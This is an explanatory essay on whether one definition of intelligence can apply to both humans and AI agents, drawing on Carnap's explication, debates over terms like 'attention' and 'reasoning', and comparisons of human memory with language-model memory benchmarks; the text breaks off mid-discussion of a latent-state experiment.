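# Defining intelligence for both humans and AI agents

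## What a shared definition of intelligence must do

Intelligence is the quality people mean when they call someone clever, quick to learn or good at working things out. Psychologists have tried to define and measure it in humans for more than a century. Computer scientists have also used the word since the 1950s, and "artificial intelligence" (AI) names both a field of research and the machines it produces. Neither psychology nor computer science has agreed on a definition. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) recounts that when Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman surveyed two dozen experts on human intelligence in 1986, they received two dozen definitions. Definitions in computer science are similarly varied.

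The disagreement matters more once people start comparing themselves with machines. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, expects a satisfactory definition to give "more intelligent" the same meaning whether we compare two people or compare a person with an AI agent, a system that perceives and acts over many steps. Otherwise one word covers two concepts, which is legitimate and sometimes harmless. Chen's example is "complexity", which for an algorithm usually concerns the time or space it uses and for a neural network often means the number of layers. Both uses serve their fields well, but nobody can sensibly ask whether the algorithm is more complex than the network. A shared definition of intelligence must allow that kind of comparison, so "more intelligent" has to name a single relation that can hold between two people or between a person and a machine,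 based on the same kind of facts.

### Language models and AI agents

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a very long calculation, and training sets the numbers in it, called *weights*. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network an enormous quantity of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable. Later training uses reward. The model attempts tasks, human raters or automatic checks score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more often.

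After that, developers usually leave the weights unchanged. The model's output depends on the weights and on the *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own earlier output. The model produces a token, adds it to the window and repeats. Surrounding software turns the model into an agent by giving it tools. The model writes a request to search the web, run code or save a file. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues.

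In a comparison, "the AI agent" could mean the model alone or the model with its tools, and the two can perform very differently. People also do better with a notebook and a calculator, but the line between person and equipment is usually clearer. Chen settles part of this by stipulating that "AI agent" refers only to systems with perception and movement comparable to a human being's, which sets aside the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection that intelligence requires a body.

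### Explication

The everyday word "intelligence" is too vague to settle whether the two sentences agree. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with "probability" and developed a method he called explication, in which a scientist replaces an inexact concept, the *explicandum*, with a more exact one, the *explicatum*, for scientific purposes (Carnap 1950, *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of the first chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*).

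Explication has two steps, as Brun explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015). The first is to make clear, with examples, which use of the word is at issue, since many words have several. Someone explicating "salt" might say that they mean the kitchen sense and not the chemist's wider one. The second step is to give exact rules for the new concept. Because the old concept was vague, Carnap saw little sense in calling the new one right or wrong. He instead judged how satisfactory it was by four criteria, all matters of degree: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

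People once used the word "fish", for example, for roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals, and Carnap insists that they were not mistaken. When zoologists excluded whales, they changed a rule of language because of facts they had discovered. They could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales. But cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have much more in common than animals that live in water do, so the narrower concept supports a larger number of general laws. Carnap calls this fruitfulness, and zoologists accepted a looser fit with ordinary speech to gain it.

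Temperature meets the four criteria more easily. *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?* (Pinder, 2017) describes replacing "warmer", as people feel it, with a quantity whose rules of use refer to thermometers. The new concept is similar to the old one because what feels warmer usually has the higher temperature, and the thermometer makes it exact. It is fruitful because it figures in laws such as the ideal gas law, and both its rules and that law are simple. When feeling and thermometer conflict, people now go by the thermometer. Carnap's example is someone who enters the same mildly heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, although the thermometer shows no change.

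Chen retells this example with temperature as molecular motion, but Carnap's version needs only a thermometer, which makes it more useful for comparing unlike things. A thermometer can measure the temperature of bathwater, iron and air without anyone first having to show that they are alike inside. A shared definition of intelligence would have to do something similar for brains and neural networks.

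Similarity is often seen as the most controversial of the four criteria, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, partly because Carnap did not specify in which respects the new concept must resemble the old. The philosopher Peter Strawson made a related objection, that replacing a concept does not solve the problem people had with it and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when stated precisely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts. Strawson's objection is stronger for intelligence than for fish. A fishmonger loses nothing when zoologists redefine "fish", because he can keep using the word in its old sense. But someone who wants to know whether machines are becoming more intelligent than people usually wants an answer in the old sense,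 and an exact answer to a slightly different question may not help them much.

### The four criteria applied to intelligence

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang applies Carnap's criteria to intelligence. He separates a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which prescribes a use for some purpose. To meet the criterion of similarity, a working definition of intelligence must apply to an ordinary human being. It must not make non-human intelligence impossible by definition, so it cannot rest on properties peculiar to human biology or history. It must also exclude some systems, since most people do not count a program that sorts lists or does arithmetic as intelligent. Chen illustrates the need for similarity by defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple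 but does not measure what people mean by intelligence.

On exactness, Wang warns against defining intelligence with equally vague words, such as "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness". Chen finds the same fault in the Cambridge Dictionary's phrase "the ability to understand and learn well". Chen also requires, as Carnap and Wang do not, that each word in the definition mean the same thing for AI agents as it does for people. His example of a word that fails is "memory", since people say that a machine's memory is full or can be expanded, but nobody says this of a person's.

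Chen's requirement is arguably separate from Carnap's. A word can be exact in each of two uses and still mean different things in them, as "complexity" does, so the requirement is closer to the first step of explication, which is to sort out which meaning is at issue. Any comparison between people and machines requires this, wherever it fits in Carnap's scheme.

Chen's remedy is to prefer words for similar functional behaviour, meaning words that describe what a process does, whatever carries it out. Wang describes both a person and a computer by three sequences: percepts P (what comes in), internal states S, and actions A (what goes out). A definition of intelligence then amounts to a choice about which of these must be similar. The strictest choice requires similarity in all three, so the computer's internal states must mirror the brain's. A functional definition drops or greatly loosens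 the requirement on S. Chen's example of a term that still applies to both people and machines is "arithmetic calculations", since 17 times 23 is 391 for a child and for a chip. But arithmetic is also on Wang's list of things that most people do not regard as intelligent when a program does them. The words that apply most easily to both people and machines may therefore capture the least of what people mean by intelligence.

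Wang and Chen want different things from fruitfulness. Wang is looking for a research goal, so he needs a definition that AI builders can use to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. Chen is looking for a measure. He asks whether researchers could test the definition at a reasonable cost, and whether an agent that does better than another in the test would probably also do better in similar situations outside it. These different purposes help explain why Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, while Chen defines it as the ability to predict and to benefit from predictions.

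They also differ on how to combine the results. Wang expects a compromise like a weighted sum of the four criteria, and admits that each researcher will choose the weights subjectively. Chen sets a minimum standard for each criterion, so a definition that is seriously deficient on any one is inadequate, however well it does on the others. Chen's rule seems better for a shared definition. Without it, a definition whose words change meaning between people and machines could still win by scoring high on fruitfulness, because psychologists have discovered so much by applying it to people alone.

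### One word, perhaps two concepts

Explication can also reveal that there was never a single concept to explicate. When scholars in Carnap's day were arguing over rival definitions of probability, he looked at what each of them was trying to define. In *On Inductive Logic*, he identifies two main meanings that need to be kept apart. Probability₁ is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and probability₂ is how often something happens in the long run. By Chen's account of the 1950 book, Carnap also held that no broader concept covers both, so anyone who argues about probability without saying which one they mean will run into trouble.

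Carnap's work on confirmation illustrates the trouble. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two things they could mean. H is *absolutely* confirmed if its probability given the evidence, P(H | E), is above some threshold. It is *incrementally* confirmed if P(H | E) is greater than its earlier probability, P(H). With a threshold of 0.8, evidence that lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.95 to 0.90 confirms it absolutely but counts against it incrementally. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several seemingly harmless assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. This absurd result arises because some of the assumptions are about absolute confirmation and the rest are about incremental confirmation.

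Something like this could easily happen with intelligence. "More intelligent people learn faster" and "whoever can solve the harder problems is more intelligent" both sound like truisms, and among people, those who learn faster may also tend to solve harder problems. Someone who applies both truisms to an AI agent that solves hard problems will conclude that it learns fast. But the agent might succeed because of a vast amount of training, in which case the two truisms are about different properties.

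Human and artificial intelligence may be two separate concepts. Gignac and Szodorai lean toward this view in their terminology, calling human intelligence a psychological construct and artificial intelligence a computational one because, they say, the two arise from different processes. Wang leans toward a single concept. He thinks that people who find talk of animal, collective or machine intelligence meaningful have already accepted a general concept with many special cases and a common nature. That argument is weak as it stands. People talked meaningfully about the probability of a theory and the probability of rolling a six long before Carnap argued that the two had no common nature.

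A shared formula would not be enough either. Carnap complained of writers who thought they had explicated probability by writing down axioms for it. Axioms leave their terms uninterpreted, so quite different things can satisfy them. Similarly, if someone defines intelligence as achieving a high value of some quantity, the same equation might hold for a person and an AI agent even though the quantity stands for something different in each.

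A shared definition may still be easier to find for intelligence than for probability, because intelligence belongs to something that acts, whether human or AI. Carnap's two concepts of probability apply to different kinds of things, since degrees of confirmation belong to propositions and frequencies to properties.

There may also be a single concept of intelligence that doesn't rank every pair. Carnap remarks that we may be able to compare two people's achievements within one science, but that it is quite unclear how to compare a physicist's work with a historian's. "More accomplished" would then be a single relation that leaves some pairs unranked. "More intelligent" could do the same, and many of the unranked pairs might consist of a person and a machine, because their strengths are distributed so differently.

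### Definitions, constructs and tests

People arguing about whether an AI agent is intelligent often confuse the definition of intelligence, the construct and the test. A definition specifies what the word means. A construct is a property that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from patterns in behaviour. Gignac and Szodorai give anxiety and self-esteem as examples, and energy from physics. A test is a procedure that produces a score. Gignac and Szodorai connect the three by giving both an abstract definition, which names the construct, and an operational definition, which describes the kind of task that would measure it. The task must be new, with the same instructions for everybody and answers that examiners can mark objectively.

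The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test, making no distinction between the definition and the test. His definition is precise, but that guarantees little. Carnap mentions psychological quantities that were precisely defined by tests but that researchers later dropped because no laws connected the scores with anything else. The risk is greater when comparing two kinds of agent, because a person and a language model can get the same score on the same questions and that score may still be evidence of different constructs.

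One of the two broad styles of definition lists abilities. The best-known example, from a statement that 52 professors signed, calls intelligence "the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas" and to learn quickly and from experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that this gives examples of intelligence without saying what unites them. The list is also hard to use for comparing people with AI agents. Every verb has to mean the same thing for both, and because the list doesn't weight the abilities, it can't show which is more intelligent when the person is better at some and the agent at others.

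Other definitions are based on an outcome. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as the "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. They define artificial intelligence in the same words, except that an artificial system achieves the goal using computational algorithms. They criticise an earlier outcome definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", partly because it does not specify the mechanism. By Chen's standard, that omission is a merit. Removing the mechanism from Gignac and Szodorai's two definitions leaves a single definition, which is some evidence that a broader concept exists.

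It is only some evidence, because the definition now depends on what counts as "novel" and as a "goal". A psychologist can choose a puzzle that a person has almost certainly never seen, but it is much harder to say what would be new to a model trained on much of the text on the internet.

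## How words pass between psychology and computing

Definitions of intelligence use everyday words, such as "novel" and "goal", and words that psychologists use more exactly, such as "attention", "learning" and "reasoning". AI researchers have borrowed many of the psychologists' words. A sentence that applies one of these words to a machine can be read in three ways. Read literally, it means that the machine has the same property that a person has, and it is false if the machine lacks it. Read technically, it uses the word in a separate sense that computer scientists have defined. Read figuratively, it may be a helpful way of talking, but the speaker doesn't mean that the machine has the property.

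A definition of intelligence that covers both humans and AI agents needs words that apply literally to both. A word with a separate technical sense in one field names two different concepts, as "complexity" does. If a word applies only as a figure of speech, nobody can measure how much of the property something has.

### Three readings of "attention"

In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, Floridi and Nobre (2024) describe attention in brain science broadly as prioritising signals relevant to guiding behaviour in the current context. Someone at a party who follows one voice and stops noticing the others is attending in this sense.

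In a language model, "attention" is the name of a calculation. At each token, the network gives a score s to every token so far in the context window. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all these tokens. The network multiplies the information stored at each token by its weight and adds up the results. For example, when the model is predicting whether "is" or "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet", one such calculation might give "keys" a weight of 0.6 and "cabinet" a weight of 0.1.

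Suppose an engineer says that the model is attending to "keys". Read technically, this means that the weight on "keys" is high, which the engineer can check. Read literally, it means that the model is doing what the party guest does, and whether that is true depends on how we define the guest's attention. Floridi and Nobre's broad description fits the calculation fairly well. The Wikipedia definition they also quote, "the concentration of awareness on some phenomenon to the exclusion of other stimuli", fits badly, because it requires awareness and because every weight is above zero, so nothing is completely excluded. The figurative reading is the natural one when a user complains that a chatbot "wasn't paying attention" to an instruction. The user means that the answer didn't reflect the instruction, and is probably not making a claim about weights or awareness.

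Floridi and Nobre think the two scientific uses of "attention" are only superficially similar. They call it a case of polysemy (one word with several related meanings), if not of homonymy (two unrelated words that look the same, like the two kinds of "bank"). Their conclusion seems hasty, since much of the contrast they draw depends on "awareness", a word that doesn't appear in their own broad description of attention. Researchers could compare a person and a model on how well each prioritises relevant signals, but not on the size of the weights, because nobody has defined such weights for a person.

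### Borrowing in both directions

Floridi and Nobre attribute the confusion to what they call conceptual borrowing. A new science develops faster than its vocabulary, so researchers take words from neighbouring fields, and the words keep their old associations. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s while seeking money for a summer study, later recalled that he had wanted a name that described the real goal. He had been disappointed that the papers in an earlier collection, with the neutral title "Automata Studies", were about automata rather than intelligence.

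Psychologists and neuroscientists were meanwhile borrowing terms from computing and information theory, such as "encoding", "channels", "capacity" and "information processing", to describe the brain. In *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), the book that launched the field of that name, Ulric Neisser compared the psychologist's task to discovering how someone had programmed a computer.

Psychology and computing may share a term only because one took it from the other, so a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a shared concept. For example, a definition of intelligence in terms of processing information may look neutral because both fields use the phrase, even if one borrowed it from the other.

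### When to take the words literally

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott complained about AI researchers who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since adopted the phrase for one of the fallacies she finds in thinking about AI, according to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023).

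McDermott argued that researchers should have evidence that a program has an ability before they name part of the program after it. He didn't argue that programs can't understand. If engineers renamed the attention mechanism in their models "weighted sum 17", the models would work exactly as before, but anyone who thought the mechanism was attention in the human sense would have to argue for that from what the calculation does.

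The philosopher Carrie Figdor starts from the opposite default. Biologists report that neurons prefer, that fruit flies decide and that bacteria communicate linguistically. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor argues that readers should normally take such reports literally, a position she calls Literalism. She compares this to vision, which people first understood from their own case, though a mantis shrimp also has real vision with a different visual system. *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* explains that her claim is about what the words refer to, and that the reports themselves may be false. *Pieces of Mind*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2018 book, gives the example of "predict". Even if neurons don't predict, the word refers to the same kind of action when applied to a neuron as when applied to a child.

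Part of Figdor's case comes from mathematical models. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to study human choices, noisy evidence for one option or the other accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the person then chooses. The same model fits the behaviour of fruit flies. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor considers the strongest rival to her position to be the view that "decide" has a separate, thinner sense when biologists apply it to flies. She asks how its defenders would draw the line without assuming that only the human version is real. Those who say that "decide" describes mere behaviour in a fly need to explain why it doesn't do the same in a person.

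Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, objects that Figdor relies on a controversial interpretation of scientific models. She adds that even if Figdor were right about the science, it wouldn't show that psychological words are changing their meaning as radically as Figdor thinks. The worry about models is serious because one equation can describe things that have little else in common. Carnap made the same complaint about people who defined probability by axioms alone.

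Figdor says that logic does not require psychological words such as "decide" to be restricted to living things, and that progress in AI may end the current restriction. In her examples, biologists observed flies before judging that "decide" was the right word. Engineers, by contrast, named the attention calculation while designing it. A literal reading is therefore harder to justify as the default for the names of a model's parts than for the results of experiments on its behaviour. McDermott's caution and Figdor's Literalism are compatible if the first applies only to the names of parts and the second only to experimental results.

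The right amount of caution may depend on the word. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, see little danger in "memory", because its psychological and computing senses have clearly separate histories, or in "learning", which they consider broad enough for both. (Floridi and Nobre disagree about "learning".) Shevlin and Halina worry about what they call rich psychological terms, such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", which have long and contested histories in cognitive science. Some of these words also have moral implications. A reader who learns that an artificial agent is "intrinsically motivated" may conclude that it has desires, or even responsibilities.

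Shevlin and Halina's main example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others. Psychologists have asked since 1978 whether chimpanzees have it. They soon realised that an animal could pass many of the tests by following a rule about behaviour, such as expecting others to go to the container where they saw food being put, so they designed tests that an animal could not pass this way. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built a neural network, ToMnet, that learned to predict how simulated agents would move around a grid. It passed a false-belief test, which requires predicting that an agent will act on outdated information. Shevlin and Halina write that psychologists would call this reading behaviour, not minds. They value the result because it showed that a system can pass the traditional tests by reading behaviour alone, which anyone who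 took the network's name literally would have missed.

Shevlin's more recent *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) makes a different distinction, between "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, and "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which mostly don't. He suggests that language models may have something like beliefs and desires to a limited degree. The newer distinction is more useful than the earlier one for a shared definition of intelligence, because a functional definition can only use shallow concepts.

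There is also a case for using mental words without deciding whether they are literally true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A chess program, for example, is easier to predict by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by studying its code. In a statistics blog post, *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers, we will find*, Jessica (2026) accepts that this can be helpful but doubts that people notice when they slip from speaking "as if" to believing it. Figdor adds that the intentional stance can't justify a lesser sense of these words for machines, since Dennett applies it to people in the same way. The stance does give "wants" the same meaning for both, but only by making it a claim about what helps an observer predict them.

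### "Reasoning" and strategic polysemy

Authors can also avoid committing to one meaning of a word. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that this is widespread in AI. Most polysemy is innocent, but for them it becomes strategic when speakers benefit from a word's everyday meaning while keeping a narrow technical definition to fall back on if anyone objects. They call this "glosslighting" and don't think it has to be deliberate, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and universities, companies and investors reward the language that causes it.

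LaCroix and colleagues take their example of "reasoning" from the paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularised the phrase "chain of thought", a technique in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei and colleagues defined a chain of thought as a series of "intermediate natural language reasoning steps", but left open whether the network was actually "reasoning", which they put in quotation marks. Their title, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, uses the word without quotation marks. Later technical reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, presented the technique as a way to improve "reasoning capabilities", meaning scores on standard tests. LaCroix and colleagues also cite researchers who wrote about thought, metacognition and deception in language models and added a footnote saying that they did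 not mean to imply "philosophical equivalence between humans and LLMs".

Scientists often give ordinary words technical senses, as physicists did with "force" and "work", and Carnap's explication is a method for doing it well. LaCroix and colleagues concede that this is normal, but they distinguish explication, in which the new concept replaces the old one, from glosslighting, in which authors exploit both at once. They also think that scientists have more responsibility when a word has strong everyday associations and a large public audience, and they mention the social damage that followed from Darwinian talk of "fitness". In their view, a footnote is not enough when authors can foresee that most readers will take the word in its ordinary sense.

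The argument describes particular texts better than it describes the whole field, because LaCroix and colleagues analyse chosen examples and don't measure how often readers are misled. Wei and colleagues, after all, stated what they were leaving undecided.

The technical sense of "reasoning" has a more basic defect when it is used to compare people with machines. Defining reasoning as producing intermediate text before an answer excludes a person who solves a puzzle silently but includes a model that prints irrelevant sentences before guessing. A functional definition would be better, such as working out what follows from the available information. Intermediate text can help a model do this, as notes on paper can help a person, but writing it isn't enough to show that a model reasons in this sense.

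### Describing people as language models

Psychological words that have become familiar in a computing sense also affect how people think about themselves. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) defines the title term as "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". People have long taken fluent speech as a sign of a mind. Now that language models are fluent, Capraro argues, some people may reverse the inference and conclude that if models can talk as humans do, humans must think as models do. The vocabulary makes this easier, because "prediction", "training data" and "pattern completion" are becoming everyday words for thought. In Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses an example. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without understanding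 them, and some people have answered that perhaps humans are stochastic parrots too.

Capraro presents an argument but no data. He says there is not yet direct evidence of how common the belief is or what effects it has, and he treats the possible harms, such as employers coming to see workers as replaceable producers of text, as hypotheses. He proposes a questionnaire to measure the belief and experiments to test whether exposure to language models strengthens it.

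His logical point doesn't depend on those results. Humans do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and he accepts comparisons of that kind. But it is a mistake to treat similar output as sufficient evidence of a similar process. Similar output isn't evidence of a different process either, so the argument doesn't establish how alike people and language models are. A functional definition is designed to leave that question open, so using one to show that a person and a model are equally intelligent would reveal very little about whether they think in the same way.

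### Qualifying old words or coining new ones

There is some evidence that word choice affects people's judgements. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of recent literature, cites a finding by Petersen and Almor that when an AI system causes harm, people divide responsibility between the system and its makers differently depending on whether the system is described as an agent or as an instrument.

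The review also collects proposals for new vocabulary. Critics of "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, have suggested "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit", which are also metaphors. Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to write "intermediate computations" instead of "reasoning traces". Yildirim and Paul coined "instrumental knowledge" for the statistical connections that let a model make useful predictions. Other cognitive scientists objected that even this term attributes too much to models.

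The alternative is to keep the old words and qualify them. Jessica likes "so-called reasoning", which signals doubt without making clear what is in doubt. Freire and colleagues accept mental words as shorthand if writers make the scope explicit and separate comparisons of function from claims about the underlying capacities. Rathkopf (2026), in *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?*, explains why such qualifications matter even when a description is literally true. Psychological words carry assumptions from the human case, such as that whoever has a belief is fairly stable and can be held to account. Current AI systems don't support those assumptions, so he wants a shared understanding of which parts of the human picture apply to these systems.

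Shevlin and Halina favour new words where machines have an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. A vision system might outperform doctors on some medical images and yet make an error that no person would, such as mistaking a toaster for an emu, and "perception" may be a poor word for that combination. New words are sensible for describing machines but less helpful for comparing them with people. If people are said to "reason" and models to "perform intermediate computations", there is no shared ability to compare, so a new word helps a shared definition only if it names something that both can have.

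Floridi and Nobre give horsepower as an example of such a word, though they use it for another purpose. James Watt wanted to show customers that his steam engines could outperform horses. He observed that a mining horse could lift about 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, and defined one horsepower as that rate, or 550 foot-pounds per second. Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform the language of AI by decree, but they hope that people will eventually stop looking for a mind in AI, just as nobody looks for hooves in an engine. Yet horsepower also allowed a literal comparison between a horse and an engine, because it measures how fast either one does work. To compare attention in the same way, researchers would have to specify what it does, such as picking out what matters for a task, and then measure how well a person and a model each do it.

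## What "memory" means in a brain and in an AI system

Chen pointed out that we say "the memory is full" or "add more memory" about machines but not about people. He grants that if someone defined intelligence as "the ability to optimize the utility of one's memory", researchers could measure it in both machines and people, but they might not be measuring the same thing.

The example works better for some kinds of memory than for others. Someone trying to hold a phone number in mind does run out of room, and some of what an AI agent retains is in a form that doesn't fill up like a disk. Whether "memory" changes meaning depends on which kind of human memory we compare with which kind of machine storage.

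### Kinds of human memory

*Working memory* holds a little information for a short time while a person uses it, for example during mental arithmetic. One measure is digit span, the longest list of digits that someone can repeat without error. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average digit span of 6.88 among 50 people recruited for a set of memory tasks. Psychologists often put the capacity of working memory at about four chunks. A chunk can be a familiar group, so "1945" may take up one chunk rather than four.

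Other kinds of memory last much longer. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished *episodic memory*, which is memory for particular events, from *semantic memory*, which is general knowledge. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) gives the example of remembering a conversation with your bank last Tuesday versus knowing that banks offer overdraft protection. *Procedural memory* is memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle.

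People partly reconstruct what they recall. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, played 114 students a recording of an unfamiliar Native American folktale, "The War of the Ghosts". Twelve hours later the students wrote down as much as they could remember, and the researchers compared their versions with the story's 42 propositions. Some students had slept in between, and some had written the story down soon after hearing it. Sleep and practice each improved accuracy compared with doing neither, but each also led students to add more events that the story implied without stating.

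Recall may also change what the brain has stored. According to *When Forgetting Preserves Memory*, Hupbach and colleagues had people learn a set of objects and then, 48 hours later, a second set. Before the second set, they reminded some participants of the first session. When recalling the first set another 48 hours later, the reminded participants included many objects from the second, while the others included very few. One explanation is *reconsolidation*, in which retrieving a memory makes it changeable until it stabilises again. Researchers still dispute whether this happens to people's memories of facts and events, as *Neural Mechanisms of Memory Retrieval and Its Links to Other Cognitive Processes* explains.

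### Where an AI agent holds information

An AI agent built on a language model can hold information in its weights, in its context window and in external stores. The weights hold what the model learned in training, so it can name the capital of France without looking it up. The weights usually stay fixed in use, so the model has no information from after its training unless someone supplies it (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *AI Meets Brain*). Training the model further can also damage what it learned earlier.

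The context window holds the current text. For each token, the network calculates a "key", which helps determine how much weight the token gets when the network processes later tokens, and a "value", the information it passes on. Software saves these in a key-value cache so the network doesn't have to recalculate them each time it processes a new token. The cache adds no information, since the network could rebuild it from the same text.

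External stores are files or databases outside the network. After a conversation, a program (often the model itself) writes a short record such as "User is allergic to tree nuts". In a common design, another network turns each record into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts on similar subjects. The software later turns the user's question into an embedding too, finds the records with the closest embeddings and copies those records into the context window. A record that the search misses has no effect on the answer.

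Chen's two phrases fit the window and the store, which can fill up and which engineers can enlarge. They fit the weights less well, because the weights have no empty slots and new training changes numbers that also carry older knowledge. In that respect, weights are more like a person's long-term memory than like a disk. Chen's phrases therefore separate kinds of storage better than they separate people from machines. His warning still stands, because a definition that mentions "memory" without specifying the kind could refer to any of these kinds of storage.

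### One allergy in two systems

Suppose a woman tells both a friend and her AI assistant that she is allergic to tree nuts. The friend's brain quickly forms a representation of the event, which may include the restaurant and the cake she refused. The assistant receives her sentence in its context window, and a program may then write a record of it. The event has changed something in both, but the friend doesn't normally decide whether to remember it, while the assistant's designers have to give it a rule for what to save.

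During storage, the friend's memory gradually stabilises through exchanges between the hippocampus and the cortex. A year later he may know about the allergy but have forgotten the dinner. The assistant's record stays the same, word for word, until a program changes it. An agent's memory is more like the friend's if the agent repeatedly summarises its history to save space. Du (2026) calls the result "summarization drift" in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. Each summary drops rare details, which can include important ones such as an allergy.

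Now the woman asks each of them for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither her request nor the record mentions almonds. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 tasks of this kind. Each task places a personal fact in the middle of a long conversation history, continues for 38 more sessions, and then asks one question about the fact and another whose answer depends on it. Across six memory systems, accuracy on the direct question reached 100%, but no system applied the fact in more than 14.4% of the indirect cases. With the fact placed directly in the context window, the same model succeeded in 84.0% of the indirect cases.

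So the model usually had the knowledge to make the connection, but the search had not retrieved the record. Keeping a short profile of the user always in its context raised the score to 68.8%. *Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models* (2025) contains a similar result for a user with a peanut allergy planning a trip to Thailand. Three standard methods failed in all 30 runs, while a method that kept the allergy information in the context in full passed 83.3%.

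The parallel is weakest here. The friend's knowledge of macarons and of the woman's allergy is in one brain, and thinking of one can bring the other to mind. The assistant selects what is relevant by comparing embeddings before it passes anything to the model. But people also forget allergies when it matters most, and neither study tested people, so we don't know how much better the friend would do.

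Updating a memory is difficult for both people and AI systems. Suppose the woman later mentions that she had an almond croissant for breakfast, on her doctor's advice. The friend may infer that her allergy is gone, though she hasn't said so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The best model tested was right 55.2% of the time, and systems often found the newer remark but failed to act on it.

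A store may also keep the old record beside the new one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) treats finding a correction and preferring it to the old fact as separate problems. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two setups that always ranked the same record first. When the model couldn't see the records' dates, its accuracy still differed between them by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. Old and new beliefs can compete in the friend's mind too. But if reconsolidation applies to him, recalling the old belief can help change it, whereas searching a store normally leaves the record unchanged.

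Finally, suppose the woman asks both of them to forget what she said. The friend can't do so at will, although he may forget in time. Dorri and Zwick write that people forget by default, whereas AI systems retain information unless designers build forgetting in. Asking a model to forget may not work either. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave models facts about 100 invented people and then asked them to forget one fact about each. GPT-5-nano, which still had access to the conversation, answered questions about those facts correctly 100% of the time before the request and 98.5% of the time after it.

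Deleting the original message isn't enough either, because later replies may reveal its contents. Ohrimenko recorded which messages the model used to write each reply, then deleted the message along with every reply that had used it. The model's accuracy on the forgotten facts fell to 2.5%, close to the 1.7% of a model that had never been told them.

### The usual pairings

Surveys of AI memory often match each kind of machine storage to a kind of human memory. Du pairs the context window with working memory, as do Liang and colleagues. The context window and working memory both hold what the system needs for the task at hand, and both have limits, but the limits are very different. All nine models that Wang and colleagues tested could repeat lists of up to twenty digits perfectly, and asking them to imitate a person with a limited memory made little consistent difference. Their scores became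 more like people's when the researchers made them answer from no more than four short notes, although they didn't always forget the same things as people.

People can also hold something in mind without writing it down. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. In separate trials, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model settles on a number before the question and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1:

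P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

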